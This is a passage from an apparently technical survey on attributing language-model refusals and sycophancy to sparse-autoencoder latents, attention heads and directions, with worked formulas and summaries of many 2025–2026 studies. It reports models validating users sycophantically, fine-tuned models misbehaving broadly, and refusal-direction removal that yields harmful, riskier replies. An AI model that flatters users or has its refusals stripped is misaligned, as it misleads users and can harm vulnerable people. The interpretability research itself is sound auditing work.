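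Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, give a version of attribution for SAE latents. Let $C$ be the response the model wrote, and let $L = -\log P(C \mid \text{prompt})$ be its loss, which is low when the response is likely. The activation at one token of the prompt is $\mathbf{x}$, its average over many varied prompts is $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, with length 1. Setting the component along $\mathbf{d}_i$ to its average changes the loss by

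$$\Delta L_i = L\big(\mathbf{x} - [(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i]\,\mathbf{d}_i\big) - L(\mathbf{x}).$$

For a small change in the activation, the loss changes by roughly the gradient $\mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L$ times that change. This gives the attribution

$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big) \approx \Delta L_i.$$

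A positive $\delta_i$ means the response would be less likely without this component, so the component contributed to the response. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta_i$ over all tokens of the prompt. For simplicity, they leave out the SAE's encoder, so a latent can get a score even where it is inactive in the SAE.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in models, keeps the encoder and multiplies each latent's strength by the gradient with respect to that strength. This amounts to comparing the latent with zero instead of its average. A latent that is equally strong on every prompt can therefore get a large attribution, even though it can't explain what is special about the prompt being studied.

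To see the formula at work, suppose the chance of refusal depends on the strengths of three latents:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = 0.5\,s_{\text{self-harm}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{dosages}} + 1.0\,s_{\text{weapons}} - 1.$$

On the paracetamol question, the latents' strengths are 3, 6 and 0, so $u = 1.1$ and the chatbot refuses 75% of the time. The gradient of the loss with respect to each strength is $-(1-p)$ times that latent's weight in $u$.

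| Latent | Strength | Average | Gradient | Attribution | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3 | 1 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Drug dosages | 6 | 1 | −0.025 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Weapons | 0 | 0 | −0.250 | 0 | 0 |

A list of the strongest latents would put drug dosages first. Attribution correctly puts self-harm first, although it underestimates both effects.

The weapons latent has the largest gradient, so adding a little of it would increase the likelihood of a refusal more than adding the same amount of either other latent, even though the student didn't mention weapons. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that the gradient alone finds latents that could cause a response and is best for choosing what to steer with, while attribution estimates which latents did cause it. They therefore recommend computing attribution on the model's own responses.

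### When the gradient is flat

Now suppose a more alarming wording raises the self-harm latent to 12 and the chance of refusal to 99.6%. Setting the latent back to 1 would lower this chance to 52% and raise the loss by 0.64. But the gradient is only −0.0018, and multiplying it by the difference of 11 gives an attribution of 0.02, about thirty times too small. Refusal is so likely that a small change in the latent makes almost no difference, although a large change would. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example with the function $1-e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ but has a gradient of only 0.034 at $x=1$.

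This is inconvenient for an auditor, because the estimate is worst for the firmest refusals. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the path from the average activation to the actual one:

$$\delta_i^{\text{IG}} = -\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)\int_0^1 \nabla L\big(\bar{\mathbf{x}}+\alpha(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\big)\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\; d\alpha.$$

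If only the self-harm latent moves, five evenly spaced points on the path give 0.63, close to the true 0.64. When all the latents move together, the result also depends on the path and the starting point.

Another remedy is to attribute to $u$ instead of the loss, which would be exact in this example because $u$ is a weighted sum. *LLM Forensics* similarly uses the difference between the model's raw scores for French and English continuations. This avoids the flat part of the final probability curve, but the network can have flat parts inside it too. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution missed many important inputs to attention heads whose attention was already concentrated on one token. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the later steps fixed most of these cases.

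Attribution can also overestimate effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimated effects of connections between components tended to be about twice the measured effects and explained only 27% of their variance. For individual SAE latents, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that gradient-based estimates matched the sign of real ablation effects far more often than estimates based on probes, a common alternative.

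Comparing several attribution methods is not a good way to check their results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that methods that agreed with one another did not necessarily agree with interventions. It makes sense to shortlist latents by attribution and then ablate them.

### Two responses to the same prompt

Many latents make a response more likely simply because it is in English or answers a question. To cancel these out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second response $C'$ to the same prompt, one without the behavior, and subtract its attribution:

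$$\delta_i^{C}-\delta_i^{C'} = -\big((\mathbf{g}_{C}-\mathbf{g}_{C'})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big).$$

Both cases have the same prompt and therefore the same activations, so a difference in means between them would be zero. Only the gradients differ. The result estimates how much each latent favored one response over the other, although sampling determined which one the model gave.

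Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two OpenAI models. They had fine-tuned the first to give inaccurate health information, after which it also misbehaved in unrelated areas. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses for the first model and 148 pairs for the second. For each model, they averaged the attribution differences over the pairs and kept the 100 latents with the largest averages. Some of the top latents for misalignment had directions close to those of the words "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

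They then tested the latents by steering, subtracting each one in the misbehaving model and adding it in a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the new responses. For comparison, they repeated this with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behavior, both when suppressing it and when inducing it, and the average change was larger.

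That comparison favors attribution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attribution, because the attribution list came from two kinds of response by one model and the activation list came from two different models. It therefore doesn't show how attribution would compare with the firing-rate rule, which uses refused and answered prompts from a single model.

The same latent ranked first in both studies, and adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because political arguments and emotional public commentary activated it most, and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary writing. Someone searching feature labels for sycophancy would probably miss it. A grader may readily mark incendiary text as misaligned, so the steering results alone don't show how much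 the latent contributed to the original responses.

This method uses the behavior only to score the latents. The dictionary, which typically has about two million latents, is general, so it was possible to find the same latent in both studies.

The nursing instructor could use the method with only the paracetamol question. If the chatbot refuses it in six of ten attempts, the instructor can compare the six refusals with the four answers. If it refuses every time, there are no answers to compare, and the instructor would have to edit the question or write an answer for the model.

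### Looking earlier than the refusal

Attribution can correctly identify a latent without explaining much. Near the decision point, the largest contribution may come from a latent for apologies or refusals. That latent firing is only a proximate cause, and the instructor wants to know what in the question made it fire.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of a Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, looks for these earlier causes. It replaces the output with the component along the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ at layer 15, measured at the last token $T$ of the prompt. It then takes the gradient of this component with respect to the layer 5 activations at every token and scores each latent by

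$$s_i = \sum_{t} \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_{5,t}}\big(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{15,T}\big).$$

The researchers wrote three harmless requests that they thought were close to the border of refusal. They then steered the model with some of the highest-scoring latents, adding them only while it read the prompt.

| Request | Some of the top latents | A refusal after steering |
|---|---|---|
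| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination | Declines to write sexually explicit content |
| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, medicine | Mentions a potentially dangerous pathogen |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, hiding things | Declines to help scam people |

The latents with the most negative scores for the hugging request included ones for social gestures, greetings and farewells. The researchers associate these with harmless readings of the prompt, so the method may also find what keeps a model from refusing.

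However, Gemma answered all three requests without steering. The study used only the gradient, so it found concepts that could have caused a refusal, but not the cause of an actual one. The researchers expect the gradient to be less informative on prompts the model already refuses, because the refusal component may have leveled off. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

The reasons given in the refusals are suggestive, but a commenter on the study pointed out that a model might refuse first and make up a reason afterwards. The stated reason does depend partly on what researchers add to the activations. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a direction from refusals over missing knowledge produced more explanations about knowledge, and adding one from safety refusals produced more about safety.

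The instructor could estimate how much an early latent, such as the one for self-harm, contributed to the paracetamol refusal by multiplying the latent's gradient by the difference between its activation and its average activation. If the gradient is close to zero, the instructor could use gradients along a path from a version of the question that the model answered.

The distinction between a proximate cause and an earlier reason also matters for fixing refusals. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, studied how models respond to social media posts by people expressing suicidal thoughts. They built a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless requests, none about suicide, and removed it from Phi-4-mini on 646 Reddit posts, half of which the model had refused or deflected in an earlier run. Explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, but the share of replies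 that a judge model flagged as risky rose from 44.7% to 71.4%, and fewer replies acknowledged the risk of suicide. So the direction helped cause the refusals, but removing it did not improve the model's understanding of the posts.

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured separately how a Qwen model produces a direction and how later layers carry its effect. They removed the refusal direction, then searched for connections between earlier components that could restore it. A connected set of 699 connections, out of 260,956, was enough to recover 99% of the refusal component at layer 15. The baseline was the same prompt with the direction removed, so the result identifies which connections write the refusal component, but not which words in the prompt caused it.

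Sycophancy was harder to trace. For one sycophancy direction, a connected set needed more than 16,000 connections to reach the researchers' 85% threshold. For a second direction, none of the sets they tried reached it. They also tested the second direction by replacing parts of the model's activations after a sycophantic instruction with those after a non-sycophantic one. Replacing only the component along the direction removed 30% of the shift toward sycophantic answers, while replacing the whole activation removed 81%. Tracing back from that direction alone would therefore miss much of what makes the model sycophantic.

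### How an opinion changes the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced the behavior through attention heads instead of starting from a direction. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering, with three versions of each. The plain version contained no opinion, and the model answered it correctly. The opinion version added a wrong statement, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", that changed the model's answer. The label-swapped version contained no opinion but swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one.

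The label-swapped version is a useful control because the model's answer also changes, for example from D to B, but it should change because the labels have been swapped. A feature that affects both changes is probably part of choosing an answer in general, while one that affects only the opinion version is more likely to be part of the sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the plain prompt and patched it into the other two runs, one layer at a time. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the original letter minus its score for the new letter. They measured the recovery of the original answer as

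$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell)-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}},$$

where "target" is the run that receives the patch. A value of 0 means that the patch has no effect, and 1 means that it fully restores the preference for the original letter.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama with 32 layers, patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, where recovery rose sharply. In the opinion run, recovery began around layer 12, so the user's opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

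Patching individual attention heads revealed two groups. Late heads had similar effects in the opinion and label-swapped runs, so they appear to retrieve whichever answer the model will give. Some earlier heads affected only the opinion run, and probes could read the user's suggested answer from their outputs. On questions selected because the opinion changed the model's answer, replacing the outputs of four of these opinion heads with those from the plain run reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Switching off a single head raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered it in the plain run by at most 6. In the Mistral and Gemma models tested, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

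Opinion heads seem to carry something more like a pointer to the user's choice than a copy of its letter, and later layers seem to resolve that pointer using the prompt. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters, and also when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. Moving an opinion head's output from one question to an unrelated one raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving an answer-retrieval head's output did.

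When the user questioned a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and didn't suggest another, only four of the top ten heads were the same as when the user proposed a specific answer in the second turn. Several of the heads involved only in the "Are you sure?" case encoded the original correct answer after the user questioned it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. That is plausible, but probes show only that the information is present, not how the heads use it.

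If the training set for a sycophancy dictionary were defined by comparing answers with and without user pressure, it would include both cases, even though they depend on largely different heads. The dictionary might separate them, but only if their activations differ at the chosen layer. In Llama, activations from layer 14 could contain the user's opinion before the model has retrieved an answer, whereas those from layer 20 would mostly reflect the answer it is about to give.

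### A refusal feature that redirects attention

Attention can also explain failures that don't look like refusals. In November 2025, Anthropic reported preliminary results on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the prompt began with a statement that the user planned to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

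The model still seemed to represent which option was right. Features for "correct answer" were more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. But the attention heads that normally carry the correct answer forward no longer reliably attended to it.

An attention head weights earlier positions by how well their keys match a query from the current position. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer matches the key features for correct answers. After a harmful statement, a "refuse and redirect" query feature interacted with key features for harm and lowered the attention to tokens where those key features were active. It hardly interacted with the correct-answer features. Subtracting the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%.

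As with the paracetamol question, the refusal feature was easier to find than everything that led to it. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but this required intervening earlier and at more layers. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over many layers or features, and notes that the parts of the activations its features did not reconstruct also interacted with the refusal feature.

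### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph tries to show all the steps together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, whose sparse features can each contribute to several later layers. For one prompt, they kept the attention patterns and normalization fixed at their actual values. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then

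$$A_{s\rightarrow t} = a_s\,w_{s\rightarrow t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\rightarrow t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of feature $s$, $w_{s\rightarrow t}$ is the weight of the paths between the two features, and $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$. The sum also includes the tokens of the prompt and the reconstruction errors. A graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the weakest parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the behavior the full graph explains.

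In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For refusals, they found that general features for harmful requests received input from features for specific kinds of harm.

The reconstruction errors appear as nodes that affect later features but have no inputs or meaning of their own. In one example, Haiku refused a garbled request for malware that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what activated the refusal features. Auditors may especially need to explain responses to unusual prompts like this one.

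Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model attends to one token rather than another. For an ordinary multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the prompt, but not why it attended to B. A standard attribution graph would likewise omit the main step in the harm-pressure result.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, so they would not show a cause such as the student not mentioning her course. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find features that are active in only one of them.

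Researchers still use these graphs cautiously. In a 2026 example, Goel and colleagues made them for 20 responses to people expressing suicidal thoughts, chosen because they took too little account of what the person had written. In Gemma 2 2B, features for distress and immediate danger occurred alongside features for hedging and disclaimers, which appeared in five of six responses. In Llama 3.2 1B, features for apology and forum-style writing were prominent.

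These were different models from those in the refusal experiments, and the researchers had not selected the responses for being refusals. One model had no public transcoders, so they used a newer one instead. They say the graphs complement the refusal experiments but don't explain them, and propose comparing graphs for posts that a model refused with graphs for similar posts that it answered.

### One refusal or many

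For the instructor's single refusal, tracing estimates how much each latent raised or lowered the chance of refusal, and can follow that effect back to particular words and earlier layers. A dictionary trained on 50,000 refusals can't provide this information by itself. The instructor can also choose what to compare the refusal with, such as an answer to the same question.

Tracing one refusal doesn't show whether its cause is common. Researchers can use a behavior-conditioned dictionary to sort thousands of refusals into kinds and estimate how common each kind is. The dictionary may also have latents for distinctions that a general dictionary misses. With the general dictionary, attribution could only assign the effects of those distinctions to broader latents or to reconstruction error.

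Averaging attributions over many refusals loses information. A latent for medical context might make refusal more likely for one question and less likely for another, and the two effects would cancel in the average. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that attributions for individual cases were better at predicting the direction of a latent's effect, but that this advantage disappeared after averaging.

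The order of the calculation matters too. If $g$ is the gradient for a latent and $c$ is its difference from average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[gc] = \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[c] + \mathrm{Cov}(g,c).$$

Multiplying an average gradient by an average activation leaves out their covariance, which is large if the latent tends to activate strongly on the prompts where it matters most. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found that the covariance term in the attribution of an ablation was of the same order as the mean activation term. The covariance term was larger in 52% of the estimates for GPT-2 and in 17 to 39% for three bigger models. An auditor should therefore compute the attribution for each refusal before averaging, and keep the individual values.

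The attribution formula needs only a direction, so it works just as well with latents from a behavior-conditioned dictionary, but the choice of the average $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ then becomes important. In the earlier example, the component along the refusal axis averaged 10 before refusals and 0 before answers. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over refusals, a typical refusal differs from it by about 0 on this axis, so the attribution is about 0 whatever the gradient. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over answers, the difference is 10, and a gradient of −0.1 gives an attribution of 1. The auditor also has to add the refusal axis to the list of directions, because the dictionary probably has no latent for it.

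## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An attribution is only an estimate, whichever dictionary supplies the directions. Suppose it ranks the self-harm latent first for the paracetamol refusal. That explanation is faithful if the latent helped to produce the refusal. The instructor can test this by changing the run in any of several ways, and a latent can pass one test and fail another.

### Four properties

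The weakest requirement is reconstruction. Explained variance measures how closely a dictionary rebuilds the activation, but ignores what the model then does. A more relevant score replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and checks how much of the behavior remains. If $B$ is the probability of refusal and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over a broad set of prompts, the score is

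$$\rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{B(\hat{\mathbf{x}})-B(\bar{\mathbf{x}})}{B(\mathbf{x})-B(\bar{\mathbf{x}})}.$$

If the chatbot refuses the paracetamol question 75% of the time normally, 40% of the time when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 5% of the time when the average activation replaces it, then $\rho_{\text{rec}} = 0.5$. The dictionary has lost half of the activation's effect on the refusal rate, which can happen even if it explains 90% of the variance.

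Sufficiency means that adding the proposed cause produces the behavior. Necessity means that removing it stops the behavior. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measure both by swapping a feature's value between matched prompts. For refusals, let $B_r$ be the average probability of refusal on a set of refused questions, and $B_a$ the average on similar questions that the model answers. $B_{a\leftarrow r}$ is the average on the answered questions after each has received the feature's value from its refused partner, and $B_{r\leftarrow a}$ is the average after the opposite swap. The two scores are

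$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B_{a\leftarrow r}-B_a}{B_r-B_a}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_r-B_{r\leftarrow a}}{B_r-B_a}.$$

Each score is a fraction of the natural difference in refusal rate between the two sets of questions. An installation score of 1 means that giving the answered questions the refused questions' feature values makes the model refuse them as often as it refuses the other set.

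The fourth property is specificity, meaning that other behavior stays intact. It has no standard formula because it depends on what else the researchers measure. They usually report the change in general knowledge, mathematics or fluency.

### Two causes of one refusal

Suppose the self-harm latent and a danger latent are both on for the paracetamol question and off for a matched question about vitamin C. The self-harm latent's scores then depend on how later layers combine the two latents.

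| How the model decides | $\rho_{\text{install}}$ | $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses if either latent is on | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses only if both are on | 0 | 1 |
| Each latent adds half of the probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either the self-harm latent or the danger latent is enough to trigger the refusal, the self-harm latent is sufficient but not necessary, because the danger latent still triggers the refusal when the self-harm latent is removed. If the refusal requires both, removing either one stops it, but adding only one does not cause it. An auditor who runs only the removal test or only the addition test could therefore call the same latent decisive or irrelevant, depending on the test.

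Che and Li found both patterns in real models. They studied questions about films, songs, cities and basketball players, which a model may decline to answer if it doesn't recognize the name. They computed a difference-in-means direction between unknown and known names for two chat models and swapped its value at the last token of the name. They did the same with a set of 147 SAE latents that a small model uses to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

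| Model and feature | Install | Remove | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unknown-name direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-name direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Pythia 70M, verb-agreement latents | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Rescue is a second test of whether the model uses a feature. Researchers edit an earlier layer in a way that changes both the feature and the behavior, then restore only the feature and measure how much of the behavior returns. If either of two latents is enough to cause a refusal, restoring one brings the refusal back, so rescue can detect a cause that removal misses. Che and Li therefore use the higher of the removal and rescue scores. By that measure, the Llama direction can produce nearly all of the behavior, but the model depends on it only a little, at least at that token. The verb-agreement latents pass all three tests, and the tool-call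 vector likewise passed its addition and subtraction tests on matched coding prompts.

The installed values have to occur naturally. Steering with a previously published Gemma latent for unknown names raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. When Che and Li set the latent to a value near the top of its normal range, that share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. When they applied the much higher value reached by steering to the name's last token alone, the share rose by 12 points. Steering can therefore push a latent far enough to trigger computations that its normal values never trigger.

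The result also depends on how much of the run the researchers edit. Che and Li fitted a refusal direction in the usual way and changed the activation's value along it at one layer and one token. Setting that value to its average for refusals raised refusals by 29 points, while setting it to its average for answers lowered them by only 6. Removing the direction at every layer and position lowered them by 45. So a weak effect from removal at the decision point may just mean that the model has the same information elsewhere.

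### Backups and redundancy

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) found an especially wide gap between sufficiency and necessity for sycophancy. The study tested Gemma 2 9B on 948 situations with social pressure to agree. System prompts told the model to play a character who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. For each "mode", the researchers subtracted the activation under a neutral character from the activation under the agreeable one, then found the directions along which these differences varied most.

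Each mode's average difference along its top eight directions was added at layer 18 of a neutral run. This recovered 0.98 of the shift toward approval-seeking and 0.86 of the shift toward warmth, but only 0.40 of the shift toward conflict avoidance. The approval-seeking result is the most reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 2.30 for warmth. The warmth score was also higher with four directions (1.21) than with eight, which is hard to reconcile with a gradual recovery of one effect.

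To test necessity, Jain and colleagues removed the directions from runs with the sycophantic characters. They measured the change in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{ablate}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}$ comes from removing the same number of random directions, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}}$ comes from setting the whole layer's output to zero. At layer 22, with 32 directions removed, the scores were 0.063 for warmth, 0.012 for conflict avoidance and 0.008 for approval-seeking. Choosing the directions differently raised the approval-seeking score to 0.068.

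The paper describes this as a behavioral change of less than 7%, but that figure is relative to the damage from wiping out a layer, not to the amount of sycophancy. The two tests also used different layers, measures and numbers of directions. The removal affected only the last token, so later layers could still use the character description in the prompt. Redundancy is a likely explanation for the gap, but these differences could account for part of it.

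Removing components in pairs is a more direct test of redundancy. If either of two latents is enough for a refusal, removing one does nothing and removing both stops it, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. If the model needs both, removing either one stops the refusal, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum. Jain and colleagues found that removing one pair of attention heads had 1.74 times the summed effect of removing each head alone, while removing another pair had 0.24 times. They call the second pair redundant, although by this reasoning redundant heads should behave like the first pair.

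Refusals also have backup latents. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found latents in two chat models that were inactive during a normal refusal but switched on when the researchers suppressed others, and then helped to sustain the refusal. A list of the latents active during a normal refusal would omit them. Gradient-based attribution would not find them reliably either, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes to the normal run and these latents respond to a large one.

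*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that chat models adopt, reports that removing a single latent rarely changed a behavior the researchers knew was tied to it. One reason it gives is that the same information is available at several tokens, so the model can recover it from one token after losing it at another. The study instead relies on steering, adding and subtracting each latent. Steering avoids the problem of backups, but it tests something closer to sufficiency and can push latents out of their normal range. The instructor would do better to remove groups of related latents at several positions, then run a rescue test.

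### Matching the strength of an intervention

Removing more latents makes specificity harder to maintain. Changing a few precise SAE latents should disturb the model less than pushing it along one broad direction. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this with refusals in Gemma 2 9B. They compared removing the latents closest to the refusal direction with steering along that direction. They scored each method by the share of previously refused harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent response.

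When they matched the two methods by this score, neither was clearly better. They then matched the methods by the relative size of the change to the activations. The table gives the SAE's score minus the other method's, in percentage points.

| SAE compared with | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction at all layers | +9 | +10 | +7 |
| Refusal direction at the SAE's layer | −3 | −6 | −29 |
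| Refusal direction at the SAE's layer, within the span of the removed latents | −1 | −4 | −20 |

The SAE's apparent advantage came from an uneven comparison. The SAE method concentrated its change at one layer, while the standard method spread a change of the same total size over the whole model. At the same layer, the plain direction had a larger effect for the same amount of change. The SAE had a much larger advantage in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but Luo and colleagues ran only the all-layer comparison on those models, so that advantage might also disappear in a same-layer comparison.

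The coherence check also mattered, because the safety judge sometimes counted degenerate text as unsafe. When the researchers removed 3,200 latents, only 31% of the responses were coherent. A person read 30 responses that the safety judge had called unsafe and the coherence check had rejected, and all 30 were degenerate text. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, after the researchers removed 1,600 latents, one judge counted harmful responses in 48% of cases. A second judge, which checked whether the response fulfilled the request, counted them in 1%. The SAE method also left this model's accuracy on school mathematics 44 to 50 points lower than the comparison method did. When removing latents seems to stop a small model from refusing, it may simply have damaged the model.

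Removing 1,600 random latents from the 9-billion-parameter model hardly affected refusals or general knowledge, but mathematics accuracy fell from 70% to 38%. An auditor who checked only refusals would have considered this a harmless control. The results also depended on whether the researchers removed refusals or strengthened them. When they strengthened refusals, using the plain direction barely changed mathematics accuracy, while amplifying the latents lowered it to between 51% and 4%, depending on the strength.

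Intervening on a random direction is a useful control if the intervention is as large as the real one. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering toward Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters in a model's output to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal length. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction on half of its cases, tested it on the other half and then swapped the halves. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. The paper also checked that removing a random direction had some effect. The removal changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, but preserved the behavior.

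### Latents that look relevant by chance

All these interventions are slow, so an auditor has to start with a shortlist. With 32,000 latents to choose from, many will be associated with refusals by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this by using knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the share of false discoveries. For each latent, it generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. A sparse classifier then receives both, and each latent gets the score

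$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. For an irrelevant latent, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of latents that score $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, the method selects the latents that score at least $\tau$, which is the smallest $t$ for which

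$$\frac{1+N_-(t)}{N_+(t)}\le q.$$

Enkhbayar tried this on film reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the label. He took the 512 latents with the highest average activation from a 70-million-parameter model and set $q$ to 10%. The method selected 129, so at most 11 latents had equally strong negative scores. He concludes that the other 75% carry no signal about sentiment, but missing the threshold doesn't prove that. The guarantee also assumes that the copies imitate the latents well. He generated them from a bell-curve model, which is a rough fit for latents that are mostly zero.

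An auditor could use "refused" and "answered" as the labels to get a cleaner shortlist than the firing-rate rule gives. But the shortlist would still show only which features are associated with refusal, not which ones cause it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that no score based only on activations and outputs can in general determine the effect of an intervention. Two models could behave identically on every activation that natural prompts produce and still respond differently when someone pushes the activation in a new direction. In one example chosen as an illustration, removing the top-ranked of 39 latents barely changed the probability of "Turkish" as the language of Turkey, while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

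### Random dictionaries and repeated training

The dictionary needs a control too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and another let them change only if they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values.

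The SAEs with restricted movement scored almost as well as ordinary ones on how easily a language model could describe their latents (0.87 versus 0.90), on identifying concepts from single latents (0.69 versus 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72). This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. The SAEs with fully random directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance instead of 85% and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. So training improves the directions, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how much an SAE has learned.

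Retraining is another check. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starts. They estimated the probability that a latent reappears as the share of the other 95 runs with a similar one:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big].$$

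The average was about 0.75. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. Removing the unstable latents hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Their share fell as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but leveled off at about 8%.

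Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting latents were stable, but many still received convincing labels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats recovering the same dictionary in every run as a minimum requirement for interpretability and oversight. Even if a latent appears in every run, the model may not use it.

### Why small refusal datasets are risky

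All of these problems are worse for a dictionary trained on 50,000 refusals. The smallest training run Gerasimov and colleagues tried used 200 times as much data. If the dictionary has memorized particular prompts, its explained variance will drop on refusals from a new source.

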